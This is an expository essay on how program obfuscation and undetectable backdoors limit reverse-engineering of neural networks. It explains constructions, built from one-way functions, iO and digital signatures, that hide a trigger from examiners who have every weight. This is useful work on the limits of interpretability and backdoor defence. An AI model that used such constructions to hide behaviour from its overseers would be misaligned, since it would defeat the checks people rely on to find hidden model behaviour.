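# Program Obfuscation and Undetectable Backdoors as Limits on Reverse-Engineering Neural Networks

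## Weights as a program, and what it would mean to decompile them

Reverse-engineering a neural network, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability, means working out what the network computes, and how, from the numbers that define it. Cryptographers have proved that a programmer can scramble certain programs so that no efficient analysis recovers what went into them. They have also proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in certain neural networks so that inspecting every weight will not reveal it. A backdoor lets whoever holds a secret change the network's output on chosen inputs. How far these proofs apply to networks trained in the ordinary way is a separate question.

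A neural network is a program, though nobody writes its instructions. In a network that decides loan applications, for example, the applicant's age, income, debts and requested amount enter as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by its own weight for that number, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The next layer does the same with the resulting list, and the last layer produces a single number that the bank reads as "approve" or "refuse". The weights start out random. A training algorithm compares the network's decisions with the correct ones in past cases, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Developers design this process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,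 2025) observes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The finished network may in effect refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, even though that rule is not written anywhere in it.

An examiner with black-box access to such a network can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access provides the full description of the model, including every weight, so the examiner can run the network on any input, record every intermediate value, and change any weight to see what happens. But the examiner still lacks an account of what the weights are for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying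 as a person might. Researchers had access to every weight but understood the method only in retrospect.

A compiler turns readable source code into a binary file for the processor and drops the variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out which stretch of memory holds which quantity and what the instructions do to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its intermediate values (activations) to memory, and a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, to a variable. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs. Olah finds hope in the fact that the same is true of ordinary programs, yet their code provides a manageable description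 of what happens on all inputs. Engineers often come to understand binaries as large as an operating system. The comparison is weaker for memory, because most bytes in an ordinary program represent one thing, while many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A trained network also never had human-written source code to recover, so decompiling it means producing a new description, shorter or more readable, of what it computes and how, with no guarantee that a good one exists.

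### Four tasks under one name

"Reverse-engineering" covers at least four tasks:

- predicting the network's outputs;
- describing the mechanism that produces them;
- deciding whether the network has some rare hidden behaviour;
- finding an input that sets the hidden behaviour off (a trigger).

Describing a network's mechanisms is easily confused with being able to predict its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues combine the two when they define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Their procedure is to break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. A description can pass any number of such tests and still omit a branch that none of the test inputs reached.

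*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train its loan classifier. Snoogle plans to sell guaranteed approvals on the side. A simplified version is enough to distinguish the four tasks. Suppose the application form has a 40-digit reference field, and the classifier evaluates every application on its merits, except that it always approves one whose reference field contains a particular secret number.

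The bank tests the classifier on a million past applications. The chance that any of them contains the secret number is about $10^6/10^{40}$, or one in $10^{34}$, so the classifier almost certainly performs exactly as one without the hidden rule would. The bank can now predict the classifier's decisions on real customers very well but has learned nothing about the hidden rule. More queries will not help, since each one eliminates only one of $10^{40}$ candidates.

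How much white-box access helps the examiner depends on how Snoogle stored the secret number. If the program contains the number in plain form, next to an instruction that compares it with the reference field, then anyone who describes the mechanism has also found the hidden behaviour and the trigger. Snoogle can hide the trigger better by using a function $f$ that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The program then stores only $y = f(s)$, where $s$ is the secret number, and approves the loan if $f$ applied to the reference field gives $y$. If $f$ maps each 40-digit number to a different 40-digit number, exactly one input gives $y$. The examiner can then describe the mechanism completely and be certain that a trigger exists, but still cannot produce it.

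One more change makes it impossible to detect whether the program has a trigger. Let $G$ be a function that stretches 40 digits into 80 digits that look random. The program now compares $G$ of the reference field with a stored 80-digit value. Snoogle may have computed that value by applying $G$ to a secret number, or it may have picked 80 digits at random. If it picked them at random, there is almost certainly no trigger, because $G$ can produce at most $10^{40}$ of the $10^{80}$ possible values. An examiner who cannot tell the outputs of $G$ from random digits can explain every instruction in the program and still not know whether it has a hidden behaviour.

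Someone can also find a backdoor's trigger without understanding its mechanism. A clerk who comes across one absurd approval, for example, has found a trigger and knows that something is wrong, but has no idea how the model produced the approval.

None of this depends on the classifier being ordinary code. Goldwasser and colleagues include a proof that a network of simple threshold units can compute any Boolean circuit without adding depth, so the weights could implement the comparison. In these examples, the check itself is still visible. Indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles whole programs, and the first undetectable backdoors, which they introduced in the same paper, are meant to hide more than the trigger.

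### Terms from complexity theory and cryptography

"Easy", "hard" and "look random" have exact meanings that refer to a size $n$, which in the loan example is the number of digits in the secret.

An algorithm, which may make random choices, is *efficient* if its running time is at most some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. Running a network on one input is efficient because it takes roughly one multiplication per weight. Trying every $n$-digit number is inefficient because there are $10^n$ of them. Goldreich (2019) explains in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that cryptographers deliberately apply this standard unevenly. The honest user's algorithm must run within one fixed, preferably small polynomial, while the adversary's may run within any polynomial.

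A quantity is *negligible* if, for every polynomial $p$, it falls below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. The chance $10^{-n}$ of guessing an $n$-digit number is negligible, and $1/n^3$ is not. An event with negligible probability stays rare even over polynomially many attempts. The *advantage* of an algorithm $A$ that tries to tell two distributions $P$ and $Q$ apart is the gap between how often it answers "1" on samples from each:

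$$\left|\Pr_{z\sim P}[A(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim Q}[A(z)=1]\right|$$

An examiner who ignores the model and flips a coin has advantage zero.

Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The stretching function $G$ is a pseudorandom generator if its outputs on random inputs are computationally indistinguishable from random digits. Goldreich sketches a proof that if two distributions can be sampled efficiently and are indistinguishable given one sample, they remain indistinguishable given polynomially many. A bank therefore gains at most a negligible advantage by buying a thousand classifiers, each with a fresh secret, instead of one.

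*Total variation distance* drops the limit on the examiner's running time. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\max_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|$$

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01. The distance caps the advantage of every algorithm, however slow. Two distributions are *statistically close* if the distance between them is small, which is a much stronger property than computational indistinguishability. The outputs of $G$ are at a distance of almost 1 from random digits, since an examiner with unlimited time could list all the outputs and check whether a given string is among them.

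A *one-way function* $f$ is efficient to compute, but given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that $f$ maps to $f(x)$. The standard candidate multiplies two primes of equal length. Multiplying is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer.

The word "random" in that definition matters. A problem is hard in the *worst case* if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, and hard in the *average case* if every efficient algorithm fails on most instances from a stated distribution. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, since half of all whole numbers are even, but factoring the product of two large random primes seems to be hard. Average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness, but the reverse does not hold in general. *Average-Case Complexity*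 (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes it as a long-standing open question whether one-way functions would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently in the worst case. Some problems, however, have been proved hard in the average case on the assumption that another problem is hard in the worst case. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) credits Ajtai with the first such proof, in 1996, for problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ajtai showed that an algorithm for solving random instances of one lattice problem could also be used to solve the hardest instances of another.

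### The form of a cryptographic limit

Every cryptographic limit on reverse-engineering has the same form. If assumption A holds, no efficient examiner can do X to models drawn from distribution D. For the loan program that stores $y=f(s)$, X is finding the secret number $s$, D is the distribution of such programs when $s$ is picked uniformly at random, and A is that $f$ is one-way. To prove this limit, suppose some efficient examiner could usually extract $s$ from the program. Then anyone could reverse $f$ on a value $y$ by writing a loan program that stores $y$ and running the examiner on it. That contradicts A, so no such examiner exists.

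Changing any one of the three can remove the limit. If X is predicting decisions on ordinary customers, the bank succeeds with a spreadsheet of test cases. If Snoogle uses an employee's birthday, padded with zeros, instead of a random number, the bank can try every date of the past century in a moment, even though $f$ is still exactly as hard to reverse on random inputs.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives two limits with different conditions, both for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose later layers meet a smoothness condition. The first limit is on telling a backdoored network from an honest one. It comes from a bound on the total variation distance between the two kinds of network and needs no hardness assumption. The second is on finding two different inputs that the network maps to nearly the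 same output. This limit rests on the hardness of lattice problems, and an examiner with unlimited time could find the backdoor by exhaustive search.

Assumption A is always a belief. If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, and Goldreich writes that the only available justification for assuming they do is the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers. In November, Lance Fortnow still counted P versus NP as unsolved in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). More specific assumptions have recently been refuted. Under the exponential time hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with $n$ variables, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. The algorithm is still far slower than any polynomial-time one, so it doesn't rule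 out one-way functions. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the statements people derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but are not necessarily false.

Lattice assumptions need more care because many backdoor constructions use them. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a quantum algorithm from Anthropic means RingLWE and ModuleLWE, two lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The algorithm takes somewhat more than polynomial time, which is too long in practice even on a large quantum computer. For one of their constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that at least one of two problems about short vectors in general lattices is hard for efficient quantum algorithms. The claim that "lattice problems are hard" is therefore too vague to check.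 Some of the relevant evidence may not be public. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a recent US National Security Agency advisory to change encryption methods, though some people now call the coverage overblown.

Without the distribution D, the claim would be false. For any single model with a secret number, a trivial program prints the number because the number is written into it. Hardness only makes sense over a family of models, with an examiner who does not know in advance which one will turn up. For undetectable backdoors, D includes a *reference distribution*, the honestly trained models that the backdoored ones have to resemble. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by naming a particular training algorithm, so a proof for an algorithm that leaves the first layer at its random starting values does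 not automatically carry over to one that adjusts every layer.

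## What program obfuscation can and cannot hide

An examiner who reads the loan programs above can see that they compare the reference field with a stored value, even when the value reveals nothing. To hide the comparison too, Snoogle would have to scramble the whole program. An *obfuscator* is an algorithm that rewrites a program so that it behaves identically but is harder to understand. Programmers have long done this informally, with meaningless variable names and tangled control flow, but a patient reader can often undo such tricks. Cryptographers wanted an obfuscator with a proof that no efficient algorithm could undo its changes.

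### The virtual black box

The most ambitious goal is to make the code worth no more than black-box access. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined this goal in 2001 and proved that no obfuscator reaches it for all programs. Their main definition is for circuits, which are programs built from AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. An obfuscator $O$ turns a circuit $C$ into a circuit $O(C)$ that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. It is a *virtual black-box* obfuscator if for every efficient examiner $A$ there is an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

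$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(|C|)$$

Here $A$ reads the obfuscated code, while $S$ receives only the size of $C$ (written $1^{|C|}$) and black-box access to $C$ (shown by the superscript). The function $\mathrm{negl}$ is negligible. Whatever $A$ can compute from the code, $S$ can compute almost as often by submitting inputs to $C$.

Both algorithms output one bit, so the definition covers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loan classifier has a hidden rule. Barak and colleagues chose this restriction because an impossibility proof is stronger when the definition demands less. If $A$ could output any string, it could output the obfuscated program itself. No simulator could match that for a function too complicated to learn from queries, because it could not write down a working program, so the definition would be impossible to satisfy for such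 functions.

### A program that leaks under any scrambling

Suppose Snoogle picks two random $k$-bit strings, $a$ and $b$, and writes two programs:

$$C_{a,b}(x)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0^k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad D_{a,b}(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$C$ returns $b$ on one secret input, $a$, and a string of zeros on every other input. $D$ takes the code of another program $P$, runs $P$ on $a$, and checks whether the result is $b$.

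An examiner who holds obfuscated versions of $C$ and $D$ can run $D$ on the code of $C$. Obfuscation leaves behaviour unchanged, so the result is always 1. Running $D$ on a program $Z$ that outputs zeros on every input gives 0, unless $b$ is all zeros, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The examiner can therefore tell $C$ from $Z$ almost perfectly without understanding either program's code.

With black-box access, an examiner can distinguish $C$ from $Z$ only by submitting $a$. $D$ doesn't help find $a$, because it outputs 0 unless the submitted program maps $a$ to $b$, and the examiner has no such program to submit. With $k=128$, a billion queries have less than a one in $10^{29}$ chance of producing any nonzero answer. A simulator with only black-box access can't match an examiner who has the code, so nobody can obfuscate this pair into virtual black boxes.

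The proof depends on the difference between being able to run a program and having its code. Code, however scrambled, is a short object that its owner can give to another program as input. Someone with black-box access to $C$ can run it as often as they like but does not have its code to give to $D$.

A single program can combine the two, using an extra input bit to select which one to run. The examiner fixes that bit to 0 to get the $C$ half and to 1 to get the $D$ half, then runs the $D$ half on the code of the $C$ half. This completes the proof for Turing machines, which are idealised programs that accept inputs of any length. The proof is harder for circuits because each half, after obfuscation, is about as large as the whole circuit, so the code of the $C$ half is too long to fit into the input of the $D$ half.

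Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the examiner feed $C$ to $D$ one gate at a time. Their new $D$ contains an encryption key and does three things:

- on request, it outputs the bits of $a$ in encrypted form;
- given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, it outputs the encrypted result;
- given $k$ encrypted bits that decrypt to $b$, it outputs $a$.

The examiner starts with the encrypted bits of $a$ and works through the gates of $C$, using $D$ to compute each gate's encrypted output. The result is an encryption of $b$, since $C(a) = b$, and the examiner exchanges it for $a$. Someone with only black-box access to $C$ can't do this because they can't see its gates.

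This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, because the encryption scheme exists if they do. The assumption is unnecessary for ruling out efficient obfuscators. An efficient virtual black-box obfuscator could hide a single bit inside a program that reveals it only on a secret input, and that hiding procedure would be a one-way function. So if one-way functions don't exist, neither do efficient virtual black-box obfuscators.

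Barak and colleagues make the leak total by adding a third part that, on input $a$, outputs the full description of $D$ and a random string. Once the examiner has $a$, the $C$ part gives $b$ and the third part gives everything else needed to write out the original source code exactly. This works on any circuit that computes the same function, even if the obfuscator had unlimited time to produce it. With only black-box access, no efficient algorithm can even tell the hidden random string from fresh random bits.

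The result extends to some neural networks because, if factoring is hard, Barak and colleagues can build their example from threshold units in a fixed number of layers. Anyone who has the weights of such a network and knows how to run one part of it on another can recover its whole design, however the designer disguises it. The result also holds if the obfuscated program can make mistakes, as long as the chance of a mistake on any given input is negligible.

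Not every program leaks. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", since it contains a part whose only purpose is to process the code of another part. A program that can be learned exactly from queries is trivial to turn into a virtual black box, because the obfuscator can make those queries itself and output what it learns. The resulting code reveals nothing beyond what black-box access would. Cryptographers have also built virtual black boxes, under strong assumptions, for programs that only check a password. The proof doesn't provide a general method for reading code, because someone examining an ordinary loan classifier has no $D$ to give its code to.

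### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions that their proof leaves standing, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), became central to cryptography. An efficient randomised algorithm $iO$ takes a circuit and a security parameter $\lambda$, a number that the user raises to make attacks harder. Its output always computes the same function as its input. For any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size with $C_0(x)=C_1(x)$ for every $x$, and for every efficient examiner $A$,

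$$\Big|\Pr[A(iO(1^\lambda,C_0))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(1^\lambda,C_1))=1]\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

One circuit for modular addition might add and carry as a person would, while another uses the Fourier method of the small transformer described earlier. If a programmer pads the smaller circuit with useless gates until both are the same size, then obfuscates one of them, no efficient examiner can tell which method the programmer used, even if the examiner knows both original circuits in full.

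The impossibility proof doesn't apply to iO, because $C$ combined with $D$ and $Z$ combined with $D$ behave differently on the secret input, and iO guarantees nothing about programs that behave differently. But this limit also makes iO look too weak to be useful, since a programmer who wants to hide a secret seldom has a second program that does exactly the same thing without containing the secret.

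Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that iO is nevertheless the best possible obfuscation. Suppose some method, perhaps an undiscovered one, turns $C$ into an equivalent circuit $C'$ that leaks as little as any circuit of its size can. If we pad $C$ to the size of $C'$ and apply iO, the result is computationally indistinguishable from $iO(C')$. Anyone who has $C'$ can compute $iO(C')$, so $iO(C')$ reveals nothing that $C'$ doesn't. Therefore $iO(C)$ leaks no more than $C'$, even though the person who obfuscated $C$ doesn't know $C'$.

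Even the "best possible" obfuscation may hide very little. For the programs in the impossibility proof, the source can be recovered from any equivalent circuit, including one produced by iO. Goldwasser and Rothblum also found that the guarantee has to be computational. If an efficient obfuscator made its output distributions statistically close for every pair of equivalent circuits, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of problem classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely.

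### What iO forbids a decompiler to learn

Suppose an ideal decompiler $N$ efficiently turns any circuit into an equivalent one in a clear standard form, and produces the same form for all equivalent circuits of the same size. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are equivalent and have the same size, then $N(C_0)=N(C_1)$, so nobody can tell from the output which of them went in. $N$ therefore meets the definition of iO, with a distinguishing advantage of exactly zero. This means iO can remove every trace of how a program was originally written and still leave the result easy to read.

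We have good reason to doubt that $N$ exists, because it would imply that P equals NP. Anyone who had $N$ could decide whether two circuits are equivalent by comparing their standard forms. They could then test whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment by writing it as a circuit and comparing it with a circuit of the same size that always outputs 0. This would solve an NP-complete problem efficiently.

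If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P, and one can efficiently find the alphabetically first circuit of a given size that is equivalent to a given circuit $C$. That circuit is a standard form, so iO would exist, and so would a decompiler that finds the shortest program for any given behaviour. The existence of iO therefore can't by itself imply that decompilation is hard. It only rules out learning things that differ between equivalent programs of the same size, such as whether the source of an addition circuit used carrying or Fourier transforms. An examiner can still trace what the obfuscated circuit does gate by gate, but that mechanism need not resemble the one in the source.

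Stronger limits need one-way functions as well. The loan program with the stretching function $G$ shows how the two work together. Consider three programs, each of which Snoogle passes through iO:

1. The classifier compares $G$ of the reference field with $y=G(s)$, where $s$ is a secret number. It has a trigger.
2. The classifier makes the same comparison, but $y$ is 80 random digits.
3. The classifier makes no comparison, and useless instructions pad it to the same size.

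An examiner who could tell program 1 from program 2 could also tell the outputs of $G$ from random digits, by putting the digits into the program, obfuscating it and examining the result. Program 2 almost certainly has no trigger, so it behaves exactly like program 3 on every input, and iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. So no efficient examiner can tell the backdoored program from the clean one, even with the source code of the plain classifier.

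The argument needs both assumptions. Without iO, the comparison is visible in the code. The pseudorandom generator, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function, is needed to connect programs 1 and 3, because they give different answers when the reference field contains $s$. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar combination to show that efficient defenders cannot always recognise a trigger when they are handed one. The reference distribution also matters. The clean program here is itself obfuscated, and a bank that expected readable code would immediately notice something odd. The same applies to the backdoors that later researchers hid in obfuscated neural networks.

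iO also comes close to supplying the one-way functions. Komargodski and colleagues showed in 2014 that if iO exists, one-way functions follow from worst-case hardness alone. Let $Z$ be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let $f(r)$ be the obfuscation of $Z$ computed with random bits $r$. Suppose someone can invert $f$. To find out whether a circuit $C$ of the same size ever outputs 1, they obfuscate $C$ and look for random bits that would turn $Z$ into exactly the same result.

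If $C$ never outputs 1, its obfuscation is indistinguishable from an obfuscation of $Z$, so the inverter usually succeeds. If $C$ outputs 1 on some input, no such random bits exist, because obfuscation never changes behaviour. Inverting $f$ would therefore solve NP-complete problems. So if iO exists, the loan argument needs only one further assumption, a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP that covers randomised algorithms.

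### Constructions and their cost

For twelve years after iO was defined, nobody knew how to build it. In 2013 Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Raykova, Sahai and Waters proposed a candidate construction. They rewrite a shallow circuit as a long product of small matrices, with the input bits determining which matrices to use. They then multiply neighbouring factors by random matrices that cancel out in the full product but make each factor look random. Finally, they encode every entry with a *multilinear map*, which lets anyone add and multiply hidden numbers a limited number of times and test whether the result is zero. Fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, extends the method from shallow circuits to all circuits.

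The multilinear maps were the weak point, because researchers had only a few experimental designs for them and attacks broke several. In 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry broke some obfuscators built on one of the main designs.

Much of the later work tried to reduce the number of multiplications needed. Cryptographers had for years used certain elliptic curves with a *bilinear* map, which allows a single multiplication of hidden numbers. That seemed too few, because the obfuscator has to evaluate a pseudorandom generator on hidden data, and known attacks break generators simple enough to compute with one multiplication.

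Jain, Lin and Sahai got around this in 2021 by splitting the generator's seed into a public and a secret part. The public part encrypts the original seed with noisy linear equations. Anyone can do the complicated steps of the calculation on the public part, leaving only one multiplication of secret numbers. The noise makes only a few outputs wrong, so the corrections fit in a short secret.

Their construction needs four problems to be hard:

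- a relative of the discrete logarithm problem, on elliptic curves with a bilinear map;
- *learning with errors* (LWE), which means solving linear equations when every equation is off by a small amount;
- *learning parity with noise* (LPN) over a large field, which means solving linear equations when a small fraction of them are completely wrong;
- breaking some pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

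Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE from the list of assumptions in 2022. In 2024, Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the special generator with a second version of LPN, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. The remaining assumptions concern elliptic curves and two kinds of noisy equations.

The constructions need more than ordinary hardness, though, because of how they turn encryption into obfuscation. They build up the input one bit at a time, following a path down a binary tree. At each step a key decrypts one ciphertext and produces the two possible next ones, until a leaf gives the program's output. With $n$ input bits the tree has $2^n$ leaves, and the security proof must handle each in turn. The attacker's small advantages at each step of the proof add up, so each must be well below $2^{-n}$.

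Cryptographers therefore assume *subexponential hardness*, meaning that for some constant $c>0$, no attacker running in time $2^{\lambda^c}$ has an advantage above $2^{-\lambda^c}$. The designer must then choose $\lambda$ larger than $n^{1/c}$. For a program with $n=100$ input bits and $c=1/4$, the security parameter must exceed $10^8$. This is still polynomial in $n$, but it helps explain why Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on iO as far from practical, even though they regard the assumptions behind iO as well founded.

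### The assumptions in December 2026

P versus NP remains open, and Lance Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that settling it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. A proof that P = NP, with a usable algorithm, would remove every limit in this section that depends on one-way functions, but iO would still exist and would serve as the ideal decompiler.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October does much less damage to assumptions of subexponential hardness than the hypothesis's name suggests. These assumptions only require attacks to take time $2^{n^c}$ for some $c$, which may be far below 1. The exponent in OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is about $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. For $n=2^{100}$, with logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant, that is about $0.66n$. To violate the assumption with $c=0.9$, an attack would need an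 exponent below about $n/1000$, and the gap widens as $n$ grows. To use the algorithm, an attacker must also rewrite the cryptographic problem as a 3-SAT formula, which usually takes many more variables than there are secret bits. According to a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow doesn't expect any version of the algorithm to beat the method that practical solvers already use.

Researchers have already used the refutation to attack cryptography directly. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from Nigel Smart, describes an attack on versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. The attack relies on a theorem from the preprints about the refutation and would overtake existing methods only at astronomically large sizes. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*,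 a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reports that a group in Bochum used the same ideas to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. It adds that the group gives no concrete estimate of the computation required for P-256, a widely used curve.

There is also a new attack on plain LWE, which has no extra structure, though the attack predates the refutation. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proves that it runs in slightly less than exponential time for some ranges of noise and modulus.

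Anthropic has a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time on module lattices, which several new encryption standards use.

| Problem | Computer | Running time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with $n$ variables | ordinary | $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, times a polynomial | Computational Complexity |
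| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over a $b$-bit prime field | ordinary | $2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$ | kjfriedo |
| Plain LWE with $n$ unknowns | ordinary | $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ | Hu |
| Some problems on module lattices of fixed rank and degree $n$ | quantum | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | CIRG |

Only the quantum algorithm contradicts subexponential hardness. Its running time is $2^{O((\log n)^2)}$, which is less than $2^{n^c}$ for every $c>0$ once $n$ is large enough. But CIRG estimate that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions. As Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, one reason is that the speed-up needs a very large degree, while the standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1024.

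The iO constructions above don't use module lattices. The 2021 version needs plain LWE, and Anthropic reported no better attack on plain lattices, either ordinary or quantum. CIRG count this and other findings in the same papers as evidence in favour of plain lattices. In August, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but the claim lasted only a short time. An August 15 update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports a proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that the algorithm itself cannot work, so correcting Simon's analysis would not make it work.

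The Bochum algorithm affects the elliptic curves less than it might seem to, because a bilinear map lets an attacker move the discrete logarithm problem from the curve into an ordinary finite field. There, the running time of an older method, the number field sieve, has an exponent of roughly the cube root of the field's size in bits. Anyone who assumed subexponential hardness for these curves therefore already had to choose $c$ below about $1/3$. A large quantum computer would break the curves completely, using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, so the iO constructions from 2021 to 2024 limit only examiners with ordinary computers. Candidates based on lattices might hold up against quantum examiners, but they need extra assumptions that are much less tested, and attacks have already refuted some of those.

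For LPN, the obvious attack is already subexponential. Suppose there are $n$ unknowns and each equation is wrong with probability $n^{-\delta}$, for some constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1. An attacker picks $n$ equations at random and hopes that all of them are correct, which happens with probability

$$(1-n^{-\delta})^n\approx e^{-n^{1-\delta}}$$

Ordinary algebra gives the answer after about $e^{n^{1-\delta}}$ attempts. The assumption behind iO allows for this, since it only needs to hold for some smaller $c$. The new lattice algorithms do not carry over directly to LPN, because they exploit small errors, while LPN errors are rare but can be any size. LPN has weaker support than lattice problems in one respect, since nobody has a proof like Ajtai's that random instances at these noise levels are as hard as the hardest ones.

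None of this accounts for the unpublished findings behind the National Security Agency's advisory. Zvi says those findings are separate from the lattice papers Anthropic has released.

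## Backdoors locked with a digital signature

When the loan program stores $y=f(s)$, one secret number opens the backdoor for everybody. A customer who buys the number from Snoogle can share it with people who would otherwise have to buy it. A clerk who notices an absurd approval can also copy the number from the form and try it on other applications. With a *digital signature*, Snoogle can instead give each customer a trigger that works only with that customer's application. The first of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors uses signatures and can be added to any classifier.

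### Signing and forging

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. $\mathrm{Gen}(1^n)$ produces a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$, where $n$ is a security parameter. $\mathrm{Sign}(sk,m)$ produces a signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$. $\mathrm{Verify}(vk,m,\sigma)$ accepts or rejects, and it always accepts a signature made on $m$ with the matching signing key. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of $sk$ should be able to make one.

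The security definition gives the forger a lot of help. The forger $A$ knows $vk$ and can request signatures on any messages it likes. It wins by producing a message and a signature that $\mathrm{Verify}$ accepts, as long as it did not receive that exact pair in answer to a request. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient $A$,

$$\Pr\big[(m^*,\sigma^*)\leftarrow A^{\mathrm{Sign}(sk,\cdot)}(vk):\ \mathrm{Verify}(vk,m^*,\sigma^*)=\text{accept}\big]\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

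One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme. Lamport published the basic idea in 1979. To prepare to sign a single bit, the signer picks two random strings, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and publishes $f(x_0)$ and $f(x_1)$, where $f$ is a one-way function. The signature on bit $b$ is $x_b$, which anyone can check by applying $f$. Someone who has seen the signature on 0 and wants to forge one on 1 must find an input that $f$ maps to $f(x_1)$, which is hard because $f$ is one-way. For a longer message, the signer prepares a pair of strings for each bit. Each key is safe for only one message, but Naor and Yung in 1989 and Rompel in 1990 found schemes that can sign many, and Rompel's requires only a one-way function.

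### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, *Backdoor*, takes the place of the training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from the data distribution and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $bk$. The second, *Activate*, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a nearby input that the classifier decides the other way:

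$$\|x-\mathrm{Activate}(x;bk)\|\le\gamma,\qquad \tilde h(\mathrm{Activate}(x;bk))=-\tilde h(x)$$

The classifier outputs $+1$ or $-1$, and $\gamma$ limits how much the input may change. In a variant for networks that output a score between $-1$ and $1$, the key holder also chooses whether the score should go to $-1$ or $1$.

Undetectability compares $\tilde h$ with a classifier $h$ from an honest training algorithm, *Train*. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for any data distribution and every efficient examiner $A$ with black-box access,

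$$\Big|\Pr[A^{h}(1^n)=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}(1^n)=1]\Big|\le\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

White-box undetectability requires the same when $A$ receives every weight. A weaker definition covers an examiner who sees only averages, such as the error rate on past applications. A backdoored classifier that meets the black-box definition must be about as accurate as the honest one, because an efficient examiner can measure accuracy on sample cases.

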